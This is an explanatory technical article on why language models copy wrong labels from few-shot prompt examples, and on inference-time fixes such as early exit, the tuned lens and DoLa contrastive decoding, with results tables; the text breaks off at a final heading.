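# Methods that stop language models repeating errors from the examples in their prompt

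## How wrong examples in a prompt produce wrong answers

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). People often put a few worked examples in the prompt because the model's answers tend to follow the pattern of the examples. When the examples contain wrong answers, the model often gives wrong answers of the same kind, even to questions it gets right without examples. Several groups of researchers have tried to recover the right answer by changing the model's computation while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights.

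The problem appears in its simplest form in sentiment classification, where the task is to label a film review as positive or negative. The table shows two versions of one short prompt. Their layout is close to the one used in *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), a UC Berkeley study that later work on the problem builds on.

| Part of the prompt | Correct labels | Permuted labels |
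|---|---|---|
| First example | Review: A warm, funny film. Answer: Positive | Review: A warm, funny film. Answer: Negative |
| Second example | Review: Two hours of tedium. Answer: Negative | Review: Two hours of tedium. Answer: Positive |
| Third example | Review: The cast is superb. Answer: Positive | Review: The cast is superb. Answer: Negative |
| Question | Review: I wanted my money back. Answer: | Review: I wanted my money back. Answer: |

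Each of the first three rows is a demonstration, a worked example that pairs an input with its answer. In-context learning means picking up a task from such demonstrations with no change to the model's weights. If the prompt held only the last row, perhaps with an instruction in front, the model would be answering zero-shot. The right-hand column has permuted labels, meaning that the two classes have swapped names, so every label is wrong. With more than two classes, each class takes the name of the next, and the last takes the name of the first, so all the sports articles might be labelled "Business" and all the business articles "Science".

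A model that followed the right-hand column exactly would call the last review positive. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the user wanted. In practice, the results are less clear-cut. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran nearly the same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters (trained weights), using SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. The model scored 90.4% with no demonstrations, 92.5% after eight correct ones, and 47.4% after eight permuted ones, which is slightly worse than chance.

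### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that comes up often below, has 28 of them. No layer overwrites the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result, so that each token has a running total, the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the total for one token after layer $\ell$, then

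$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m_\ell$ that of its MLP, a block that processes each token's vector separately. The attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and it copies some information from the tokens with large weights into the stream of the current one. A layer has many heads (16 in GPT-J) and they work side by side. Any influence of a demonstration on the answer to the final question has to pass through them.

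After the last layer, $L$, the model converts the residual stream of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_L)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token, so multiplying it by the rescaled vector gives each token a score, called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. In the film example, the answer depends on whether "Positive" or "Negative" has the higher probability.

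An especially important kind of attention head is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 as a head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and the latest token is "Ada". An induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". Looser versions match similar text instead of identical text, so they can link a new hostile review to the labels that followed earlier hostile reviews. This helps when the demonstrations are correct, but when their labels are permuted, the head copies the wrong label. Halawi and colleagues call heads that do this false induction heads.

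### Measuring the damage

The accuracy gap is the accuracy after correct demonstrations minus the accuracy after incorrect ones. A gap of zero means the correctness of the labels made no difference to accuracy. On a two-class task, a model that perfectly reproduced any consistent labelling would have an accuracy of 1 after correct demonstrations and 0 after incorrect ones, for a gap of 1.

Raw accuracy is a poor measure to subtract because models favour certain labels whatever the input, so Halawi and colleagues report calibrated accuracy. With two labels, an answer counts as correct when the probability of the true label is above that label's median probability over the dataset. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.71 on three positive reviews, and of 0.78, 0.66 and 0.60 on three negative ones. All six values exceed 0.5, so the model always answers "Positive"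 and its raw accuracy is 50%. With the median, 0.745, as the threshold, the model is right about four reviews and wrong about two, the positive one at 0.71 and the negative one at 0.78, so its calibrated accuracy is 67%.

For $k$ labels, the threshold is the $(k-1)/k$ quantile, so with four news topics, the probability of the true topic must be in the top quarter of the probabilities the model gives that topic across inputs. The method assumes that the classes are equally common and requires the model's probabilities on many inputs to evaluate any one of them. A calibrated score can therefore be much better than what a user would see when asking a single question.

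### Permuted, random and half-correct labels

Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters on 14 text classification datasets, including sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase and news topics. For every model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts, each with its own demonstrations and permutation of the labels, and varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 40 (20 for GPT2-XL, which only accepts shorter prompts). On most datasets, the gap in accuracy between correct and permuted labels grew as they added demonstrations. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J averaged 65.5% calibrated accuracy with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted ones, a gap of about 28 percentage points. The gap was smaller in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), at about 16 points, and in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion), at about 12 points.

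GPT-J's accuracy fell at least in good part because the model reproduced the pattern of errors in its demonstrations, rather than becoming confused and answering more or less at random. The researchers tested this on the nine datasets with more than two classes, since a two-class task has only one wrong label and cannot separate the two explanations. They counted how often GPT-J picked the particular label that the permutation assigned to the input. That rate rose steadily and had doubled after 40 demonstrations.

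Prompts with fewer wrong labels do less harm. GPT-J's gap at 40 demonstrations was 0.15 with random labels, where each demonstration's label is chosen at random, and 0.12 with half-correct labels, where half the demonstrations are right and half follow the permutation. A random label is right half the time with two classes, and less often with more. Both gaps are about half of 0.28, roughly as expected if the harm grows with the share of wrong labels. With 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% wrong labels, accuracy moved smoothly between the two extremes.

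### Why random labels can look harmless

This seems to conflict with a well-known earlier result. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared correct with random labels on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 demonstrations and models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. They concluded that demonstrations help mostly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, and that correctly pairing inputs with labels matters little.

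Part of the answer is that Min and colleagues drew the random labels uniformly, so about half of them were right on a two-class task. When they made every label wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. It lost much less on multiple-choice questions, and MetaICL, a model trained specifically for in-context learning, lost much less on both kinds of task.

The way accuracy was measured helps explain the gap between ten points and 28. For that classification test, Min and colleagues used the "channel" method, which measures how probable the input is given each label, instead of the usual direct method, which measures how probable each label is given the input. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found that the channel method makes models less sensitive to wrong labels. In their own set-up, over 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points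 for each percentage point of labels that they made wrong. At that rate, going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points, close to what Halawi and colleagues later measured on GPT-J with a partly different set of tasks. The effect varied widely between datasets. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between the two extremes, while wrong labels hardly mattered on tasks where the model was barely better than guessing, because it had little accuracy to lose.

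Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test on the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, using every number of demonstrations that fits in the prompt. They measured both accuracy and the probability of the true label. Wherever a model beat guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered the true label's probability. With LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, this happened on all nine tasks. Accuracy often changed much less, because the true label can lose a lot of probability and still be the most likely one. The damage also grew with more demonstrations, which a test with a fixed set of 16 cannot show.

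The finding of Min and colleagues holds for random labels in the conditions they tested, but it does not extend to labels that are all wrong in the same way. Their point about format also holds, as Krishna Kumar's results illustrate. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may or may not mean the same thing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 40.6% zero-shot, 78.4% with eight correct demonstrations, and 71.6% with eight permuted ones.

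In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested flipped labels on several model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels, and only large models switched to the flipped meaning. Models the size of GPT-J are more susceptible than this result implies. The 47.4% on SST-2 suggests an effect between immunity and a full switch, which would have pushed accuracy towards zero. Krishna Kumar also found no coherent switch in any of eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In this range, permuted labels seem to disrupt models' use of the ordinary meaning without making them fully adopt the new one.

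### A single error, and a single label

Someone writing a prompt is more likely to get one example wrong by accident than all of them. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested the effect of one wrong example among several correct ones on four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. In their Operator Induction task, the examples are sums with a question mark in place of the operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and the model has to work out that the mark means plus to solve the next one. In their other task, the model learns from examples what an invented word means. They corrupted one example, for instance by giving "7 ? 2" the answer 5 when all the others were additions.

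Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case, in Operator Induction. The loss persisted even when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct, and its size depended on the wrong one's position in the list. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in Operator Induction, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. Guessing between the two possible wrong operators would give about 50%, so both models followed the corrupted operator more often than chance, but the effect is smaller than the percentages alone suggest.

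Unlike with film reviews, the models had no earlier knowledge of the answer to fall back on in these tasks, which matters for any attempt at repair. With no demonstrations in the prompt, the four models scored 32% to 42% on Operator Induction, which has three operators to choose from, and 3% to 8% on the invented words. The single error disrupted their reading of the other demonstrations.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave all eight demonstrations the same label. In the main task, the input is a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and the answer is "dog" or "cat". When every demonstration was labeled "cat", six base models (models not trained to follow instructions) of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, and four of them got none right. With balanced labels, the same models scored between 51% and 86%. Random labels lowered accuracy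 much less than identical wrong labels in a version with four animals, where three models scored 78% to 92% with balanced labels, 45% to 73% with random ones, and 0% when every demonstration had the same wrong animal.

The last few demonstrations strongly affect the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 42% on dogs when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and 0% when all eight were. Placing one corrective demonstration just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but placing it at the start of the prompt changed nothing. Liu also tried a mixture of five nonsense labels, including "foo" and "bar". The models then assigned 42% to 67% of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Since the labels varied, copying one repeated word cannot fully explain the wrong answers.

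Liu's percentages are not directly comparable with those of Halawi and colleagues, because Liu scored only the class that was missing from the labels and did not calibrate in the main test. A general bias towards "cat" is therefore enough to produce a score of zero. When Liu corrected for this bias in Pythia-1B, accuracy on the animal task rose from 0% to 60%. Liu attributes the remaining 40 points to an effect that calibration cannot remove, but the model scored about the same (56%) with balanced labels. Formatting the prompt as a chat reduced the gap in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 18 points and gave odd, partly reversed results in a Qwen model.

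### Larger models and other kinds of error

The evidence for the strongest commercial models comes from a related problem, in which the prompt contains an earlier wrong solution instead of labelled demonstrations. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own previous reply. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 38% on mathematical problems and 40% on coding. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two failed drafts and told them to check each draft first. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 6 points, and nothing on some tests.

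Reasoning at length before answering may explain part of that resistance. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, and that increasing model size does not help. Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode switched on no longer show this effect. But Jiao and colleagues also ran Qwen3 in thinking mode, and one bad demonstration still harmed its performance. This may be because the model had only the demonstrations to reason from in their tasks.

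### Where an intervention can act

The methods intervene at different points in the equations above. Removing an attention head deletes its contribution to $a_\ell$, while rescaling makes that contribution, or the attention weights behind it, larger or smaller. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, often to the residual stream at a chosen layer. Taking the answer from an earlier layer means applying $W_U$ to some $h_\ell$ instead of $h_L$, which skips the later layers. Contrastive methods adjust the output scores by comparing them with the scores from another layer or another prompt.

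These methods can recover a right answer only if the model has computed it somewhere, or would have done so without the interference. This is probably true for film reviews, since the model can classify them without demonstrations. It is less certain for "8 ? 6 = 14", because the evidence for the right answer reaches the final token through attention to the same demonstrations that contain the error.

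## Taking the answer from an earlier layer

If wrong labels in the prompt cause errors in the model's later layers, the last token's vector may already favour the right answer about halfway through the model. The most direct way to use this is early exit, which takes the answer from an intermediate layer and ignores every layer above it.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The procedure changes one symbol in the output formula. With GPT-J and a prompt that ends in "Answer:", one runs the prompt as usual up to, say, layer 16. Then one takes the last token's residual-stream vector and passes it to the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix, as if it had come out of layer 28, the last one:

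$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

The last step is to compare the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative". Interpretability researchers call this kind of reading the logit lens. Using it as the model's answer is called early exit. Neither method requires training.

The final vector is the intermediate one plus everything that the later layers contribute:

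$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} (a_j + m_j)$$

Early exit amounts to setting that sum to zero. The output matrix can be applied to $h_\ell$, which has the right length, but the middle layers may not store information in a form the matrix can decode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, calls this the critical limitation of the plain logit lens and adds that the readings are correlational. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a token that ranks first at layer 10 before later layers overwrite it. The fact that the readings are correlational matters less if the goal is only to get more right answers. If answers from layer 16 are right more often than answers from layer 28, the gain is real whatever the later layers do. It matters more for the claim that the late layers cause the errors, which needs a separate test.

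### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues measured accuracy at every layer of their 11 models. With correct demonstrations, accuracy tends to rise with depth. With permuted or random labels, it follows nearly the same curve through the early layers, then declines. They call the depth at which the two curves separate the critical layer, and define it as the layer where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final value. In GPT-J, this happens between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Because accuracy declines after this point, an intermediate layer gives a better answer than the last one. They call this overthinking, though the term doesn't refer to long written reasoning here.

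By that definition, half of the final gap is already present at the critical layer. Exiting earlier would avoid more of the harm, but predictions from very early layers are of little use. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) looked at each layer's top prediction as models continued Wikipedia passages. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They also gave the model classification and multiple-choice questions with four examples in the prompt. The permitted answers reached the top ranks within the first half of the model's layers, and the model chose between them later.

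They checked this with an experiment that does not depend on reading intermediate predictions. They took a vector from one layer of Pythia-6.9B as it processed a sentiment question, then inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. So the model does settle on a set of possible answers partway through its layers.

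A useful exit layer has to come after the label words become likely but before the wrong demonstrations have much effect. There may be few such layers, since Halawi and colleagues found that the accuracy gap emerges as the label words gain probability.

### How much accuracy the exit recovers

The table gives Halawi and colleagues' results for three models with their late layers removed, averaged over 14 datasets. They dropped everything after layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL, and 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. They also tried removing only the attention heads or only the MLPs from those layers. The figures are calibrated accuracies in per cent, with one standard error, and the last column is the difference between them.

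| Model | What runs | Permuted labels | Correct labels | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Full model | 37.42 ± 1.47 | 65.54 ± 1.42 | 28.12 |
| GPT-J | No late layers | 47.72 ± 1.46 | 64.00 ± 1.41 | 16.28 |
| GPT-J | No late attention | 47.58 ± 1.47 | 64.46 ± 1.39 | 16.88 |
| GPT-J | No late MLPs | 37.97 ± 1.49 | 65.84 ± 1.40 | 27.87 |
| GPT2-XL | Full model | 41.97 ± 1.49 | 54.19 ± 1.51 | 12.22 |
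| GPT2-XL | No late layers | 44.63 ± 1.50 | 53.68 ± 1.50 | 9.05 |
| GPT2-XL | No late attention | 46.09 ± 1.49 | 54.09 ± 1.49 | 8.00 |
| GPT2-XL | No late MLPs | 42.88 ± 1.48 | 52.47 ± 1.51 | 9.59 |
| GPT-NeoX | Full model | 45.19 ± 1.47 | 61.68 ± 1.41 | 16.49 |
| GPT-NeoX | No late layers | 46.06 ± 1.49 | 62.15 ± 1.42 | 16.09 |
| GPT-NeoX | No late attention | 44.44 ± 1.47 | 60.86 ± 1.43 | 16.42 |
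| GPT-NeoX | No late MLPs | 44.78 ± 1.48 | 56.78 ± 1.34 | 12.00 |

Dropping GPT-J's late layers raises its accuracy by 10.30 points when the examples in the prompt have permuted labels and lowers it by 1.54 points when the labels are correct. This narrows the gap between the two conditions by 42%, from 28.12 to 16.28 points, a large effect for a change that needs no training and lets the model run with less computation. But with permuted labels, GPT-J's accuracy still averages less than 50%, about 18 points below the full model's accuracy with correct labels.

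GPT-NeoX barely changes. Its gap goes from 16.49 to 16.09 points, a reduction of 2%. GPT2-XL falls in between, with a reduction of 26%.

The smaller differences may be due to chance, depending on the size of the standard errors. If the two figures being compared are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2 points. GPT-J's gain is then about five standard errors, GPT2-XL's gain of 2.66 points is a little over one, and GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.87 is less than half of one. GPT-J's loss of 1.54 points could also be chance. These standard errors may be too large, though, because they are about what 1,000 prompts would give, and each average covers 14 datasets with 1,000 prompts each. If they were scaled down to match, GPT2-XL's gain and GPT-J's loss would both look real, but GPT-NeoX's gain would still be doubtful. Neither calculation accounts for how much the averages would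 change with a different choice of datasets.

The averages also depend on the exit layer, and the best layer varies with the model, the dataset and the wording of the prompt. Halawi and colleagues saw overthinking in all 11 models, including the three instruction-tuned ones, and found no sign that larger models avoid it. Random and half-correct labels gave similar curves. In a preliminary test of a different problem, they began the prompt with an instruction to ignore everything else and output "NONE". On eight tasks, exiting GPT-NeoX at layer 20 gave better accuracy than running the whole model.

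### Late attention or late MLPs

Exiting early removes both the late attention heads and the late MLPs, so it cannot show which of them causes the harm. Removing them separately points to the attention heads. In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads gives 47.58% after permuted labels, about the same as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late MLPs gives 37.97%, about the same as the full model. This is expected, because a wrong label that arrives in the late layers has to come through an attention head there.

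Halawi and colleagues conclude that late attention, more than the MLPs, causes overthinking. The table supports this strongly for GPT-J and fairly well for GPT2-XL, where removing late attention alone does slightly better than exiting early. It doesn't support this for GPT-NeoX, where removing late attention slightly lowers accuracy after permuted labels. This could be because the cut comes too late. In the instruction-tuned version of GPT-NeoX, the two curves separate at layers 10 to 13. If the base model is similar, a cut after layer 32 leaves about twenty layers of attention that can still copy wrong labels.

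GPT-NeoX also shows why the gap can mislead on its own. Removing the model's late MLPs narrows the gap by 4.49 points, the largest reduction of the three removals, but it lowers accuracy after both correct and permuted labels. The gap narrows only because accuracy after correct labels falls further, by 4.90 points.

### The tuned lens

In some models, the plain logit lens gets almost no usable answer from earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it yields no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction is often the token the model has just read. The lens's predictions are also biased towards certain words regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution at most layers differs from the final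 layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model (160 million parameters) and a large one (12 billion) differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, translates each layer's vector before decoding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ are learned separately for each layer, while the model stays fixed. The logit lens treats the contributions of the skipped layers as zero, but those contributions may be far from zero on average, so $b_\ell$ supplies a typical value instead. The matrix corrects for the fact that features can lie along different directions at different depths.

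Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the decoded probabilities come as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities, over a large sample of ordinary text:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}\right)\right]$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training uses no task labels, so it does not push the lens to learn to solve the task by itself. Training a full set of lenses takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from it, as one trained on Vicuna directly.

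A lens trained to imitate the final layer can still give the right answer when the final layer gives the wrong one. It is trained on ordinary text and takes only one token's vector as input at a time, so it cannot copy a label directly from the demonstrations. However, if the wrong label has already reached the last token by layer $\ell$, the lens can decode it and even make it more prominent.

Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to repeat Halawi and colleagues' experiment on BLOOM-560M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. They show results for SICK, a dataset with three possible answers in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. After incorrect demonstrations, calibrated accuracy peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and then fell to the level of guessing, about 0.33. The pattern therefore extends to models on which the plain logit lens does not work,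 but even at the best layer these models were right less than half the time.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a decoding accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 when reading the middle layers directly and 0.30 to 0.36 when using a learned lens to translate them. This more recent measurement suggests that the translation matters most in the middle layers, where an exit would normally be.

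### Exiting on a single question

All the accuracies in the table are calibrated, which hides how strongly intermediate layers can be biased towards one label. Gupta and colleagues used a tuned lens to track Pythia-6.9B's predictions across layers on sentiment questions, and found that "positive" was on average the more probable label until the last layer. On multiple-choice questions, the middle layers were biased towards option A, and GPT2-XL had more extreme biases of this kind. Taking the more probable label from a middle layer without calibration may therefore give "positive" for good and bad reviews alike.

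Calibration corrects for such a preference, but it requires many other inputs and knowledge of how common each class is. With the median as the threshold, about half of the inputs count as positive. If 90% of a company's reviews are positive, at least 40% of the answers will be wrong, however good the model is. A different quantile would fix that, but choosing it requires knowing that 90% of the reviews are positive.

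Halawi and colleagues also scored GPT-J without calibration. The early readings were much noisier and, on some datasets, no better than the baseline. Exiting early still beat the full model on most datasets, so the benefit does not come from calibration alone.

### A reading of 100%, on one class

Liu reports what looks like a much larger recovery, using Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, and a prompt in which every demonstration is labelled "cat". The logit lens gives the right answer for close to 100% of the test descriptions at layers 9 to 11, but for none of them by layer 14. Liu takes this to mean that the model computes the correct answer and then overwrites it. If so, exiting at layer 10 would repair almost every error.

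However, these figures, like Liu's main results, cover only descriptions of dogs. That is reasonable for testing the final answer, because a model that has seen only "cat" labels gets the cats right trivially, but it makes the middle layers' scores hard to interpret. A layer that ranked "dog" above "cat" for every input would score 100% here, but only 50%, the same as guessing, on an equal mix of dogs and cats.

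The prompts with balanced labels make this explanation more plausible. They also gave readings near 100% at layers 9 to 11 and then lost accuracy, ending at 49%. Their demonstrations were correct, so misleading labels cannot explain that drop. A general lean towards "dog" in the middle layers, which later layers remove, would explain both curves and would resemble the preferences that Gupta and colleagues found in other models.

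Liu argues that any bias should cancel out because both conditions use the same lens and the same target word. This argument supports only conclusions about the difference between the conditions. At layers 9 to 11 there is almost no difference, and the claim depends on the absolute level. Liu also ran the test in reverse, labelling every demonstration "dog" and testing on cats, and accuracy was again between 0% and 10%. But that check covers only final answers, and the model sizes listed for it match the Pythia family rather than Llama.

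Liu also copied attention outputs from a prompt with balanced labels into the misleading prompt. Doing this in five of Llama's layers closed 89% of the gap, which is good evidence that attention carries the effect of the labels. But the copied outputs came from a run with correct demonstrations, so the result gives little evidence about what layers 9 to 11 had computed beforehand. Layer-by-layer readings for cat descriptions would show this. Without them, the 100% does not measure how many answers early exit could correct.

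### When the answer has to come from the demonstrations

The layer readings look quite different in Operator Induction, the arithmetic task of Jiao and colleagues, when one of the demonstrations is wrong.

To get interpretable readings, they changed the question so that the model had to name the operation (plus, minus or multiplication) instead of calculating a result. In the early layers, the probabilities of the correct and wrong operations were both so close to zero that they left those layers out of their plot. Both operations appeared together, and only in the late layers. In their main example with one wrong demonstration, the probabilities in the first clearly visible reading were 0.026 for the correct operation and 0.025 for the wrong one. They rose to 0.517 and 0.297 a few layers before the end, then fell to 0.393 and 0.221 at the end.

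The correct operation leads by nearly the same ratio in the last two readings, about 1.7 and 1.8 to one, so taking the answer a few layers earlier would not obviously help. Further back, the lead disappears. These readings show no stretch of layers like the one in GPT-J's classification tasks, where the wrong demonstrations had not yet done most of their harm. The readings are averages, though, and might hide individual questions that an earlier layer gets right. Classification also only requires ranking the probabilities, which is possible even when they are tiny, but values rounded to three decimals cannot show whether the correct operation was ahead in the early layers.

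Using linear probes, Jiao and colleagues did find traces of both operations much earlier, mainly in the early-to-middle layers. A probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's vectors to detect particular information. Its success is weaker evidence than success with the logit lens, because a probe can detect information that the model never turns into an answer. These probes learned to detect whether an operation was present anywhere among the demonstrations. Since both operations were in the prompt, one would expect the probes to detect both, and this does not mean that the model had distinguished the right one from the wrong one.

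A tuned lens might reveal predictions at earlier layers than the plain lens that Jiao and colleagues used. In *Legible Transformers*, the tuned lens's learned translation made a word-completion pattern visible six layers earlier. But an earlier reading would help only if the correct operation ranked above the incorrect one at that layer.

### Free-form text

The experiments by Halawi, Belrose, Liu and their colleagues all score the model's choice between a few fixed labels. They do not test whether early exit can repair an explanation, a program or a worked solution that follows bad examples. The closest evidence comes from research that uses early exit to save computing time.

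In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured what share of its layers a model could skip while generating text. They used an idealised test in which the exit rule is given in advance how similar each layer's output is to the final one, and they allowed accuracy to fall by no more than about 5 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B could skip 2.13% of its layers, Llama-3-8B 0.04%, and Qwen3-8B 0.62%. The highest figure they list was 4.48%, for OpenAI's open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the figures ranged from zero to 7.26%. Each test used 100 prompts and no demonstrations.

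The figures from Wei and colleagues are much lower than the classification results. Halawi and colleagues exited Llama-2-7B after 19 of its 32 layers, skipping 41% of them, and when the examples had permuted labels, this beat the full model on all 14 datasets. Part of the difference is that exiting early to save time works best when the early layer agrees with the last one, while correcting errors requires it to disagree where bad examples have misled the last layer. The low figures therefore don't rule out using an earlier layer to correct errors, but they do suggest that a modern model needs most of its layers to produce usable text. In Llama-3-8B and the Qwen models, similarity to the final output stayed modest through most of the layers and rose sharply only near the end.

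Generating text also creates more chances for error. A classification may need only one token from the early layer, while a worked solution may need two hundred, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If an early layer gave an acceptable token 99% of the time, independently at each step, only about 13% of 200-token answers would contain no bad token. Some bad tokens are harmless, but many ruin an answer in mathematics or code.

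The tokens that matter most may also be the hardest to read from an early layer. Gupta and colleagues found that models predict punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" correctly at relatively shallow layers, while nouns and verbs need more layers. In factual answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needs the most layers and the rest need far fewer. The first token usually determines which answer the model gives, so exiting at a fixed layer would be most likely to cause an error where the model has to overrule a bad example.

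## Contrasting layers or prompts during decoding

Early exit discards whatever the later layers contribute. Contrastive decoding keeps the last layer's prediction but adjusts it by comparing it with a second prediction, which can come from an earlier layer or from a different prompt. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, give a general form:

$$\text{softmax}\left(z^+ + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\right)$$

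Here $z^+$ holds the logits of the prediction to strengthen, $z^-$ holds those of the prediction to weaken, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. A token gains if its logit is higher in $z^+$ than in $z^-$. This could correct a copied error if the error had a higher logit in $z^-$. Most well-known methods instead use the prediction that depends more on the prompt as $z^+$, so one would expect them to make copying worse.

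### How DoLa works

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed "decoding by contrasting layers" to reduce the false statements that models make up. The method assumes that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers. When LLaMA-7B has to name the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has about the same probability in every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later ones. A token whose probability rises in the later layers should therefore be more likely to be true.

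For each new token, DoLa first looks for an early layer to compare with the last one. It applies the logit lens to a range of layers, which Chuang and colleagues chose separately for each benchmark, and takes the layer $M$ whose prediction differs most from the final prediction:

$$M = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \text{JSD}\left(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell\right)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two distributions is their average $D_{KL}$ from their midpoint. It is zero when they are identical. A large value means the model changed its prediction a lot after layer $M$. When Chuang and colleagues picked the layer at random instead, the results were worse than with no contrast.

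DoLa then drops every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. Without this step, a token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would beat almost everything else, because its probability grew a thousandfold. Each remaining token gets the score

$$F(x) = \log p_L(x) - \log p_M(x)$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For longer texts, Chuang and colleagues also penalised repetition, since DoLa sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences.

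They tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and FACTOR, where the model must pick the factually correct continuation of a passage from four options. The table gives scores in per cent without and with DoLa. MC1 is how often the model ranks the best answer first, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to true answers.

| Model | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, MC2 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia |
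|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 |

DoLa's MC2 gains of 13 to 23 points are large, but MC2 depends on how widely the scores are spread as well as on their order, and subtracting one set of log probabilities from another changes the spread. MC1, like the accuracies in the classification experiments, depends only on which answer comes first. DoLa clearly improved MC1 for the smallest model and made little difference for the other three. Its FACTOR gains range from 0.2 to 3.7 points.

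### Why the direction matters for copied errors

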